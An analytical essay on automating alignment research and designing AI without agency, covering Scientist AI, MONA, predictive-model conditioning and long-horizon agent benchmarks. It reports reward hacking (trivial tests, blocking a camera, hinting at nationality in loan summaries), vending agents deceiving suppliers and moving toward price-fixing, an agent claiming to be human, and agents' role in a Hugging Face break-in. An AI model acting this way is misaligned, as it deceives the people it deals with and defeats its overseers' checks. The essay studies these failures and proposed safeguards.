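They also tried something closer to Leike's plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the audit score itself, so the comparison favors its method. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the good behavior would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where the critics expect trouble.

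### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no numerical score to improve. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answer. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

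One question was about the "personas" a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and AI reviewers to criticize its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre." In the second, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data and, when they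 failed, concluded that no such method would work.

Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring the question, but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake or hide results, and if anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

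Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so Opus 4.8 alone was not the cause. METR's November results were similar, since its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

### How far does the first success carry?

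The two experiments are unusually easy to compare because their main agents ran on the same model.

| | Ten alignment failures | Two open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What counts as success | Benchmarks chosen in advance | The agent has to work it out |
| Feedback | A score after each training run | Written criticism |
| Attempts | About 150 methods for each failure | One paper for each question |
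| Result | Improvement on all ten | Both papers rejected |

The comparison suggests that having a clear target explains much of the difference, although the agents' software and the number of attempts also differed. When a program could score each attempt, agents could recover from poor judgment by trying something else. On the open questions, they had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and they often decided badly.

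This supports Christiano's claim that AI would help with alignment before it became catastrophic. Opus 4.8 found training methods that reduce known kinds of misbehavior, although it was not capable of taking over anything. Its search was also narrow, because it could only propose ways to train a small model. But the search produced another AI, and a method that hid that model's bad behavior from the benchmarks could score as well as one that removed it. The harm would then appear only when people used the model.

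It is less clear how much this success helps with the problems Yudkowsky had in mind, because people had already noticed the ten failures and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues list failures that nobody has measured yet as one of the main risks of letting AI align other AI. They suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, and checking its predictions against earlier generations. That would make part of an open-ended question measurable, but it works only if future failures resemble past ones.

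Hard-to-judge research could also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a program in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. It argues that even if no AI sabotages the work, the research could look convincing and still contain a serious error that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. If they all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 20%.

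The rejected papers don't show this happening, since people and AI reviewers both found serious problems with them. But an obviously bad paper is easy to reject, and Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. They point out that reinforcement learning with a reliable AI reviewer could make the agents better researchers. But as with monitors for cheating, the training would also favor whatever flaws the reviewer misses.

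A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* fears that other AI research will always be easier to automate than alignment. A company can measure its AI's abilities by something as simple as revenue, and it can recover from most mistakes. Suppose agents make measurable work ten times as fast and don't speed up the rest. If 95% of ordinary AI research is measurable, it becomes about seven times as fast (1/(0.05 + 0.095)). If only 60% of alignment research is measurable, it becomes about twice as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.06)). In the example where dangerous AI is 10 years of research away and the solution to alignment is 20, dangerous AI would then arrive after about a year and a half, and the solution after about nine years.

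The percentages are invented, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of leading AI development depends on open-ended research. Carlsmith's plan could also raise the measurable share of alignment research. For example, researchers could hide known errors in safety arguments and score AI reviewers on how many they find. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers trained this way also catch new kinds of errors. If they do, success on measurable work would carry over to some of the work that can't be measured.

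The open questions also partly support Byrnes's objection. The agents gave up on promising ideas, didn't return to them and left much of their budget unused. Training them to be more persistent might make them better researchers, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be very persistent. A human researcher could supply the persistence instead, but progress would then still be limited by the shortage of good human researchers, which Leike wanted to escape.

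So far, AI has become capable of serious harm before becoming good at independent research on questions without a score. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and in the same summer it failed to answer an open-ended research question well. Breaking into a company is far short of taking over the world, so there may still be a range of capability in which AI can do all of alignment research safely.

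## Can useful AI be built without agency on purpose?

Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect AI to become dangerous in ways nobody chose if developers train it hard enough to achieve results. Some researchers therefore want to build AI that does useful intellectual work without that kind of training. In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that software would be like this by default, but under the newer proposals developers would have to design it that way.

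### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the best-known attempt to build useful AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would not train either part to bring about any outcome. People could use the system to speed up science, check what other AI agents propose to do, and help build smarter AI more safely.

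Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since worked out the design in more detail. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe it, the system would work like this:

1. Software sorts the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date.
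2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true.
3. On harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system combines the estimates.
4. A scaffold of ordinary, readable code decides whether to release the answer.

The sorting is supposed to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it. Suppose a shop's website claims that a herb cures colds, and the Predictor would give this a 10% chance without the website. If shops make such claims 90% of the time when the claims are true and 80% of the time when they are false, the website raises the probability only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. A language model trained on the same page would simply become more likely to write that the herb cures colds.

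Byrnes thinks today's models owe most of their good behavior to copying people, while Bengio worries that they also copy people's deceptions and drive to survive. If Byrnes is right, the sorting removes a source of decency as well as danger. Bengio answers that a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't need decency, because it isn't trying to do anything.

Whether that is true depends on how the Predictor is trained. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make it come true by playing badly. To avoid giving the Predictor a similar incentive, developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They could add later events to the data for the next version, but only as ordinary records. They also couldn't choose between versions by how well they did in use. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked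 best would break this rule even if it used no reinforcement learning.

Forecasts can still change what they describe. Depositors may stay calm if the Predictor gives their bank a 5% chance of failing this month, but withdraw their money if it gives a 90% chance, so either forecast could prove accurate. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This prevents the forecast from steering events, but the bank's managers need a forecast for the real world.

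Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group whose members fit the data about equally well, before training favors any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

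Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to make many coordinated errors about safety, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The proof makes their disagreement with Yudkowsky more precise but doesn't settle it, since he could accept the formula and still think C is enormous. He thinks training on hard problems produces general, goal-directed patterns of thought because they work, even if nobody rewards the goals themselves.

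### Asking for text from a different world

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered how to get useful work from a pretrained language model, assuming it is only a predictor. People would describe a situation in which somebody has solved their problem, and the model would predict what that person wrote. To get help with alignment, for example, they might give the model the title page of a paper by an excellent research team that has had many years to work on the question.

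The main danger is that the model might predict text written by a dangerous AI. Suppose the model is prompted with the title page of a research paper dated in the future, and it assigns a 5% probability to AI systems writing most research by that date. If an AI would produce such a paper half the time and human researchers 1% of the time, the chance that an AI wrote it is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. The model could then produce what a scheming AI would write, although the model itself isn't scheming.

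If people asked for a more modest paper, one that human researchers would produce 20% of the time, the chance that its author was an AI would fall to about 12%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that people could plausibly do, and describing worlds where powerful AI is unlikely. These precautions are sensible, but they limit the method most on problems too hard for people, which are the problems the necessity claim is about.

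### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a different arrangement, comprehensive AI services. Each service would deliver one kind of result with a limited budget and limited time. One might translate a contract, another design a pump, and a third look for faults in the pump. Some services would build new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but none of them would need a long-term goal covering the whole. Drexler thinks dangerous agents could still emerge quite easily, but that people with powerful services would be better able to deal with them.

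AI has developed partly as Drexler described. Google's AI co-mathematician, for instance, divides a problem among agents with different jobs. But these agents all run on the same general model, which can do far more than any one job requires. So each agent is limited mostly by its instructions and permissions.

Such limits can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, when agents with separate, bounded tasks ended up working on a shared plan that nobody had assigned. Drexler's arrangement might still be safer than one agent with a permanent goal, but people would have to enforce the boundaries between services as carefully as they define the tasks.

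### Rewarding a step before seeing where it leads

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent but changes what its training rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes only one step ahead, while an overseer judges whether that step will be useful later. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had summarized Yudkowsky's argument in 2021.

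Let r(i) be the reward at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … up to the last step,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to maximize

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to.

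In one experiment, a small Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing a program that passed them. When the problem was to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Ordinary training had reinforced easy tests because they led to a higher reward at the next step. With MONA, the program's reward wasn't used to train the model's test writing, and the model wrote a program that sorted the list.

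In another experiment, which has clearer numbers, an agent on a grid of 16 squares has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, which earns the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives these results. The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, and the third comes from Heath's own experiments.

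| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best overseer that learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal overseer got its judgments from a program that already solved the task in the intended way, and no such program exists for an open research problem. Heath's more realistic overseer also prevented cheating, but the agent usually failed at the task and could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so more training might help a lot.

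MONA's safety also depends on the overseer not basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone. In their invented data, an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses did so only 70% of the time. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4. With ordinary training, it scored higher because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers instead based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hints returned even with MONA.

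In the loan experiment, MONA lost only the performance that came from cheating. But it would also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. They prove that MONA can do better than an expert whose judgment it relies on, but they think it would have great difficulty finding a move like that. If the hardest problems require many such moves, MONA loses much of the ability that, under the necessity claim, they need.

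MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. Developers would have to keep each step small enough that the overseer could judge it and the agent couldn't do serious harm in it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought developers could probably detect cheating and fix it before it caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack wasn't a catastrophe, but OpenAI took a week to connect it with its own agents, which makes relying on detection look riskier.

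### What if somebody loops the answers?

Suppose a chemical company wants a permit and has access to an honest predictor. The company writes a short program that drafts 1,000 letters to the regulator and uses the predictor to estimate each letter's chance of getting the permit. An honest letter has a 40% chance, so the program sends one that conceals a leak, which has a 65% chance. It then reads the reply and repeats the process. Every prediction is truthful and the predictor has no goal of its own, but the predictor and the program together are an agent that deceives people.

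The strongest objection to building useful AI without agency is that someone can add the agency later. Tallinn raised it in 2011 with his example of a main loop, and it also applies to Ngo's hypothetical planner. A user of Hubinger's method could describe a world in which the company got its permit, then ask for the letter the company sent. A coordinator could give Drexler's services one small task after another until they had carried out a plan that none of them contained. MONA already produces agents, but a developer can turn it back into ordinary reinforcement learning by extending the training horizon to the end of the task.

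The designers have several replies, which meet different objections.

| Reply | Objection it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never train on the results of answers | The predictor might acquire goals and slant its answers | A user can supply a goal and loop honest answers |
| Limit the questions | Forecasts might steer events or reproduce a dangerous AI's writing | Some of the most useful questions are about what to do in the real world |
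| Use the predictor as a guard | An agent or a loop might choose a harmful action | The guard works only if people define the harm and leave the guard switched on |

MONA's version of the first reply is that training gives the agent no reason to set up a reward at a later step. Such training doesn't protect people from an overseer with bad aims, who could approve every step of a harmful plan.

The guard is the most direct answer to the loop. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a series of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The scaffold compares the risk of harm with and without an answer. If the risk would be 1% without one, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about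 42, from 1:99 to 3:7.

A guard like this could also block the letter about the leak if its designers had counted deceiving a regulator as harm. But limiting the risk of each action doesn't automatically limit the total risk. If a loop takes 1,000 actions that each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from everything the system releases, and the guard can take earlier answers into account.

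They don't claim to have ruled out the loop. Their guarantees cover only whether the Predictor itself has hidden goals, and they leave misuse and agents built on top of the Predictor to other work. This division is reasonable, since a guard that might be scheming would be useless. But the loop supplies the search that Yudkowsky worries about, and a better predictor makes that search stronger.

Even harmless science needs some kind of loop. The 2025 paper suggests using the predictor's probabilities to choose experiments, without training an agent to do it. A program could, for example, pick the experiment it expects to be most informative. That goal is much narrower than pursuing profit, but the Hugging Face attackers were also largely looking for information about how a grader worked. If the available actions included breaking into a rival laboratory's records, the program might choose that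 for the information it would gain. To prevent this, the program would need a fixed list of permitted experiments, a guard, or both.

### What exists so far

Nobody has publicly shown a working Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the idea but described no trained system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety argument, but reports no results. It also lists what the sorting software must do, but gives no algorithm for it, and this software may be one of the hardest parts to build.

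The closest working system to a Scientist AI is probably AlphaFold 2, which was trained without any reward for what biologists did with its predictions. But AlphaFold 2 learned from laboratory measurements, while a Scientist AI would have to judge statements on subjects where almost all the evidence is what people have written.

MONA has working code and published experiments, but the language tasks in the original study had only two steps, and the longer tasks took place on a small grid. Ordinary RLHF resembles MONA when people rate one answer at a time, which may help explain why the chatbots of 2023 showed so little long-term planning. A fair test for today's agents would be to train two copies of a strong model on long research tasks, one with MONA and one with ordinary reinforcement learning, and compare how often they cheat and how many of the hardest tasks they complete. Hubinger's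 method for getting superhuman research is still mostly a proposal. Parts of Drexler's picture exist, but without the strict boundaries it needs.

The competition claim applies even if one of these designs works perfectly. A company that sells only predictions would still compete with companies that sell finished work, and Gwern expected customers to prefer the finished work. The designers are also drawn to agents. LawZero is already researching extensions that act, and Bengio hopes eventually to use Scientist AI as a foundation for safe agents.

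A guard has better commercial prospects than a system that only answers questions, because companies can add it to the agents their customers already want. The companies would still have to let it block profitable work and keep it running during risky tests, whereas OpenAI switched off filters before the Hugging Face attack.

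## Which tasks are still said to need an autonomous long-term agent?

An AI that answers one question at a time can already prove theorems, and agents that stop when the job is done can write software. People who think these systems won't be enough usually point to longer and vaguer tasks, such as running an organization, coping with unfamiliar settings, pursuing a research program, making centuries of scientific progress, and preventing anyone from building AI that destroys the world.

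Each of these tasks needs a lasting goal, but the AI itself doesn't have to hold it. A shop's owner can remember that the shop should make a profit, and a scaffold can repeat an instruction before every step. So for each task we can ask whether one system must hold the goal throughout, or whether people or a scaffold could hold it without making the work too slow to be useful.

### Running an organization

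In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo contrasted mathematics with being a CEO. He thought a CEO needs coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and an awareness of their own thinking, while mathematics is much more about recognizing patterns. Yudkowsky considered profitable tasks much more problematic than theorem proving.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a small version of the CEO's job. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy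 could reach about $63,000. The table compares this estimate with scores from the leaderboard and three newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

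The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though nobody knows whether the rise will stay linear.

Losing track of the goal probably explains little of this gap. The top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they stand out mostly because they find good prices. The instructions also state the goal, and the software provides notes and reminders. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. At that pace, the owner of a real business could read every message before it went out. This would hardly slow a vending machine down, but it might be enough work that the owner would prefer to run the machine herself.

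The models' conduct fits Byrnes's worry about AI that aims at results. The instructions make a model's bank balance the only measure of its success, and all three newer models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a contest in which models ran competing vending machines. Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers and broke 11 truces with other models. At one point it recognized that fixing prices might be illegal, but later moved toward similar schemes.

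Opus 5 also paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. So a model could succeed without ignoring refunds, even in a contest that rewarded only money.

AI agents have a mixed record running real shops. Claude first ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The business did better in a second phase, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles were all introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in December 2025, a kiosk at the Wall Street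 Journal bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin even though a second AI was in charge of the goal as its chief executive.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Without any sales, the rent of $7,500 a month would alone use up the money in a little over 13 months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that an AI-run café in Stockholm did well, but after only about two weeks. One shop and one café are weak evidence either way, since many businesses with human managers fail too.

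### Finding a way through unfamiliar settings

A model that runs a shop can draw on a lot of human writing about shops. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to remove that advantage. It puts a system into abstract puzzle worlds it hasn't seen before and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

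Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own software for managing what the model keeps in its context. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* presents the gap as a reason to be careful with the higher score. The model was the same both times, so the scaffold accounts for the 37-point difference. At least part of the ability to keep track of an unfamiliar task can therefore come from outside the model, in ordinary software that its developers can inspect and change.

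The foundation itself says that closed puzzles, in which an action always has the same effect, don't capture the complexity of the real world. The video game Minecraft is less predictable. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in which Astra got further than any earlier AI. Then a Creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding its best equipment and the bed that set its restart point, and Astra did almost nothing but farm potatoes for the next several hours.

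A machine that wanted things in Soares's sense would have gone back to work on its original target. Astra's drift is only one episode, but it shows that even the best model available for a long task can drift from its goal after a setback. It also suggests an easy remedy. People were watching the game live and wanted Astra to play faster. A message from one of them might have been enough, or a scaffold that checked for progress every hour, and neither would have slowed the game much.

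### Pursuing a research program

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra was finally the automated research intern he had wanted. The newsletter Latent Space, whose writers had early access, reported that Astra could choose and train models, direct other agents and stay coherent over billions of tokens on a single task. The writers said they weren't qualified to judge the claims about research.

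The agents that wrote the two rejected papers stayed coherent and kept track of their questions to the end, but they had poor judgment about what to try next. A person can supply that judgment. Large research programs have also rarely depended on one person keeping the goal in mind. The work that made AlphaFold possible took about 50 years, and a shared public database gave it continuity as individual scientists joined and left.

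Whether human direction is too slow depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose a person needs a day to read the results and choose the next experiment. If the experiment itself takes nine days, removing the person makes the program only 11% faster. If it takes one day, removing the person makes the program twice as fast, and if it takes a tenth of a day, 11 times as fast. People can therefore direct research on living cells without slowing it much, because faster AI doesn't make cells grow faster. In AI research, which is what OpenAI's target is for, many experiments are just programs, so companies will have a much stronger reason to take people out.

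### Byrnes's sealed box

Byrnes proposed a harder test in his replies to comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. The test would seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then check whether they had made the kind of scientific and technological progress that humanity has made since 30,000 BC. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do this, and that any AI able to do it would be ruthless by default.

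He considers two ways to store the new knowledge. The models could keep textbooks on every new science in their context, but he thinks they struggle with large amounts of interrelated material that is far from their training data. The box could instead continually update the models, but then something has to decide which ideas to keep. If it keeps whatever seems right, he expects errors to compound until the whole system breaks down.

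Suppose each new idea builds on the one before, and 1% of the ideas the system keeps are wrong. The chance that a chain of 100 ideas contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 ideas it is less than 1%. If a check catches nine out of ten errors, the chance for 500 ideas rises to about 61%. Byrnes is surely right that the box needs such a check, and he thinks the check has to select ideas by their consequences.

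But selecting ideas by results is different from selecting actions by results. In mathematics, a box full of provers could keep every theorem whose proof passes a check in Lean, and build on those theorems for centuries. This process wouldn't reward the provers for deceiving anybody, though it might reward them for finding bugs in Lean. Even this box might fill up with trivial results, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is interesting. Byrnes's inference is stronger for a whole economy, where inventors also compete for money and influence, and some of the strategies that succeed are ruthless.

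A commenter objected that people would pass the test, so a model that failed it would just be a poor imitation of a person. History also suggests that no single system has to have the goal. People in 30,000 BC pursued much nearer goals than the steam engine, and later generations kept what worked.

The box excludes people by design, but a real project could include them. Suppose AI researchers work 100 times as fast as humans, so they do a thousand years of research in ten. They stop occasionally so that people can spend one day deciding what to keep and what to work on next.

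| Research between reviews, at human pace | Time needed for 1,000 years of research |
|---|---|
| No reviews | 10 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 month | 43 years |
| 1 week | 153 years |

Yearly reviews would cause very little delay, but the reviewers would have one day to understand a year's work by an entire research community and would probably miss a lot. Weekly reviews would be far more thorough, but they would slow the work so much that a rival without them would finish more than a century earlier.

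### Is there a weak pivotal act?

The hardest task Yudkowsky describes is the pivotal act. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years. Within that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He argued that if people could do this without superintelligence, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. His usual example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this. He said he had in mind an act that would be easier to align an AI to do, but that it was also far outside what is politically acceptable.

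In 2022 he said that no weak pivotal act exists. He argued that an AI weak enough to be safe can't stop other developers, and one of them will build something stronger a few months later.

Some critics think the idea of a pivotal act is misleading. Nuclear power plants, for example, owe most of their safety to many layers of protection rather than to a single intervention. Christiano likewise expected AI to reduce the danger in many smaller ways. Carlsmith thinks that AIs of intermediate ability could do a great deal of useful work, including alignment research, if they followed instructions about as reliably as current models do. They would need a firm disposition to reject rogue options, such as resisting shutdown, rather than long-term goals of their own. He thinks this leaves much more room for error than trying to build an AI whose values are good enough to run the world. He concedes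 that an AI with some long-term goals might still look for the nearest harmful strategy that this disposition doesn't rule out.

People who defend the term reply that many plans that sound helpful would not end the danger, even together. An example with invented numbers shows when each side would be right. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody builds AI that destroys the world. Disaster within 20 years is then about 99% likely. Five ordinary improvements that each cut the remaining risk by a third would lower it to 2.6% a year, but the chance of disaster within 20 years would still be 41%.

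If continued improvements halve the yearly risk every year, the total chance of disaster never exceeds about 35%, however long people wait. Steady improvement can therefore substitute for a pivotal act, although a single round of improvements only delays disaster. Most of the remaining danger would come in the first few years, when a pivotal act would help most.

A pivotal act doesn't obviously require an agent with long-term goals. Yudkowsky listed limits on how much an AI can keep in mind among the tactics that would make such an act less dangerous, though not safe. His case depends on how much power the act takes and how little time there is. People could pursue the goal of preventing a catastrophe themselves, through laws, treaties and inspections, but these take years to set up. If his window of three months to two years is right, they would probably come too late unless governments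 had started well beforehand.

### Is the pessimistic case unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that could turn out wrong before it is too late. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models that were this capable and this easy to make friendly, but later said their theory had always been compatible with such models. In the book the essay criticizes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behavior reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone.

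They also reject the claim that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. They expect a long series of intermediate stages between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. They compare an AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. Developers could notice and fix problems during these stages, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

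One commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the feared behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a reasonable defense, but if today's systems are too weak to show the danger, their misbehavior can't be strong evidence for it. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about people who treat every bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but learn nothing from the absence of more incidents. Another commenter thought it didn't matter whether AI's motives were alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

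The charge of unfalsifiability doesn't apply to all of the older argument, because at least two of its claims could have been proven false. One was that competition would lead companies to turn tools into agents. The other was Yudkowsky's suspicion that bigger models alone would not lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI," which would have been wrong if pretraining alone had been enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that created AGI. Even if he is right, that would not disprove Yudkowsky's suspicion, because OpenAI added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

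The charge is much fairer when applied to his claim about pivotal acts. The only direct way to test whether a weak act would suffice is to wait and see if the world survives. Barnett and colleagues' confidence in trial and error has a related weakness, because a company can learn from a failure only if it notices the failure in time. OpenAI did learn from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and changed its practices, as they would expect, but their essay offers no way to tell when developers are about to reach a stage where they won't notice failures in time.

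| Task | Claim | Latest evidence | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an organization | Ngo: needs coherence, memory and motivation, unlike mathematics | Astra made about a quarter of the estimated human profit in a simulation; results in real shops are mixed | Whether agents can run a real business for years, and do it honestly |
| Unfamiliar settings | Needs a system that keeps its aim while it learns | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the scaffold, but drifted after a setback in Minecraft | Whether success on closed puzzles carries over to the open world |
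| A research program | OpenAI: an automated researcher could set its own questions by March 2028 | Agents stay coherent for a long time but choose badly on open questions | Whether people can keep choosing the questions once experiments take minutes |
| Centuries of progress | Byrnes: only a consequentialist AI could do it, and it would be ruthless by default | Nobody has run the test; in mathematics, Lean can do some of the selecting | Whether selecting ideas by results makes an AI ruthless |
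| Preventing a catastrophe | Yudkowsky: no weak act is enough; Christiano and Carlsmith: many smaller improvements may be | No direct test | How much time people will have, and whether improvements will keep coming |
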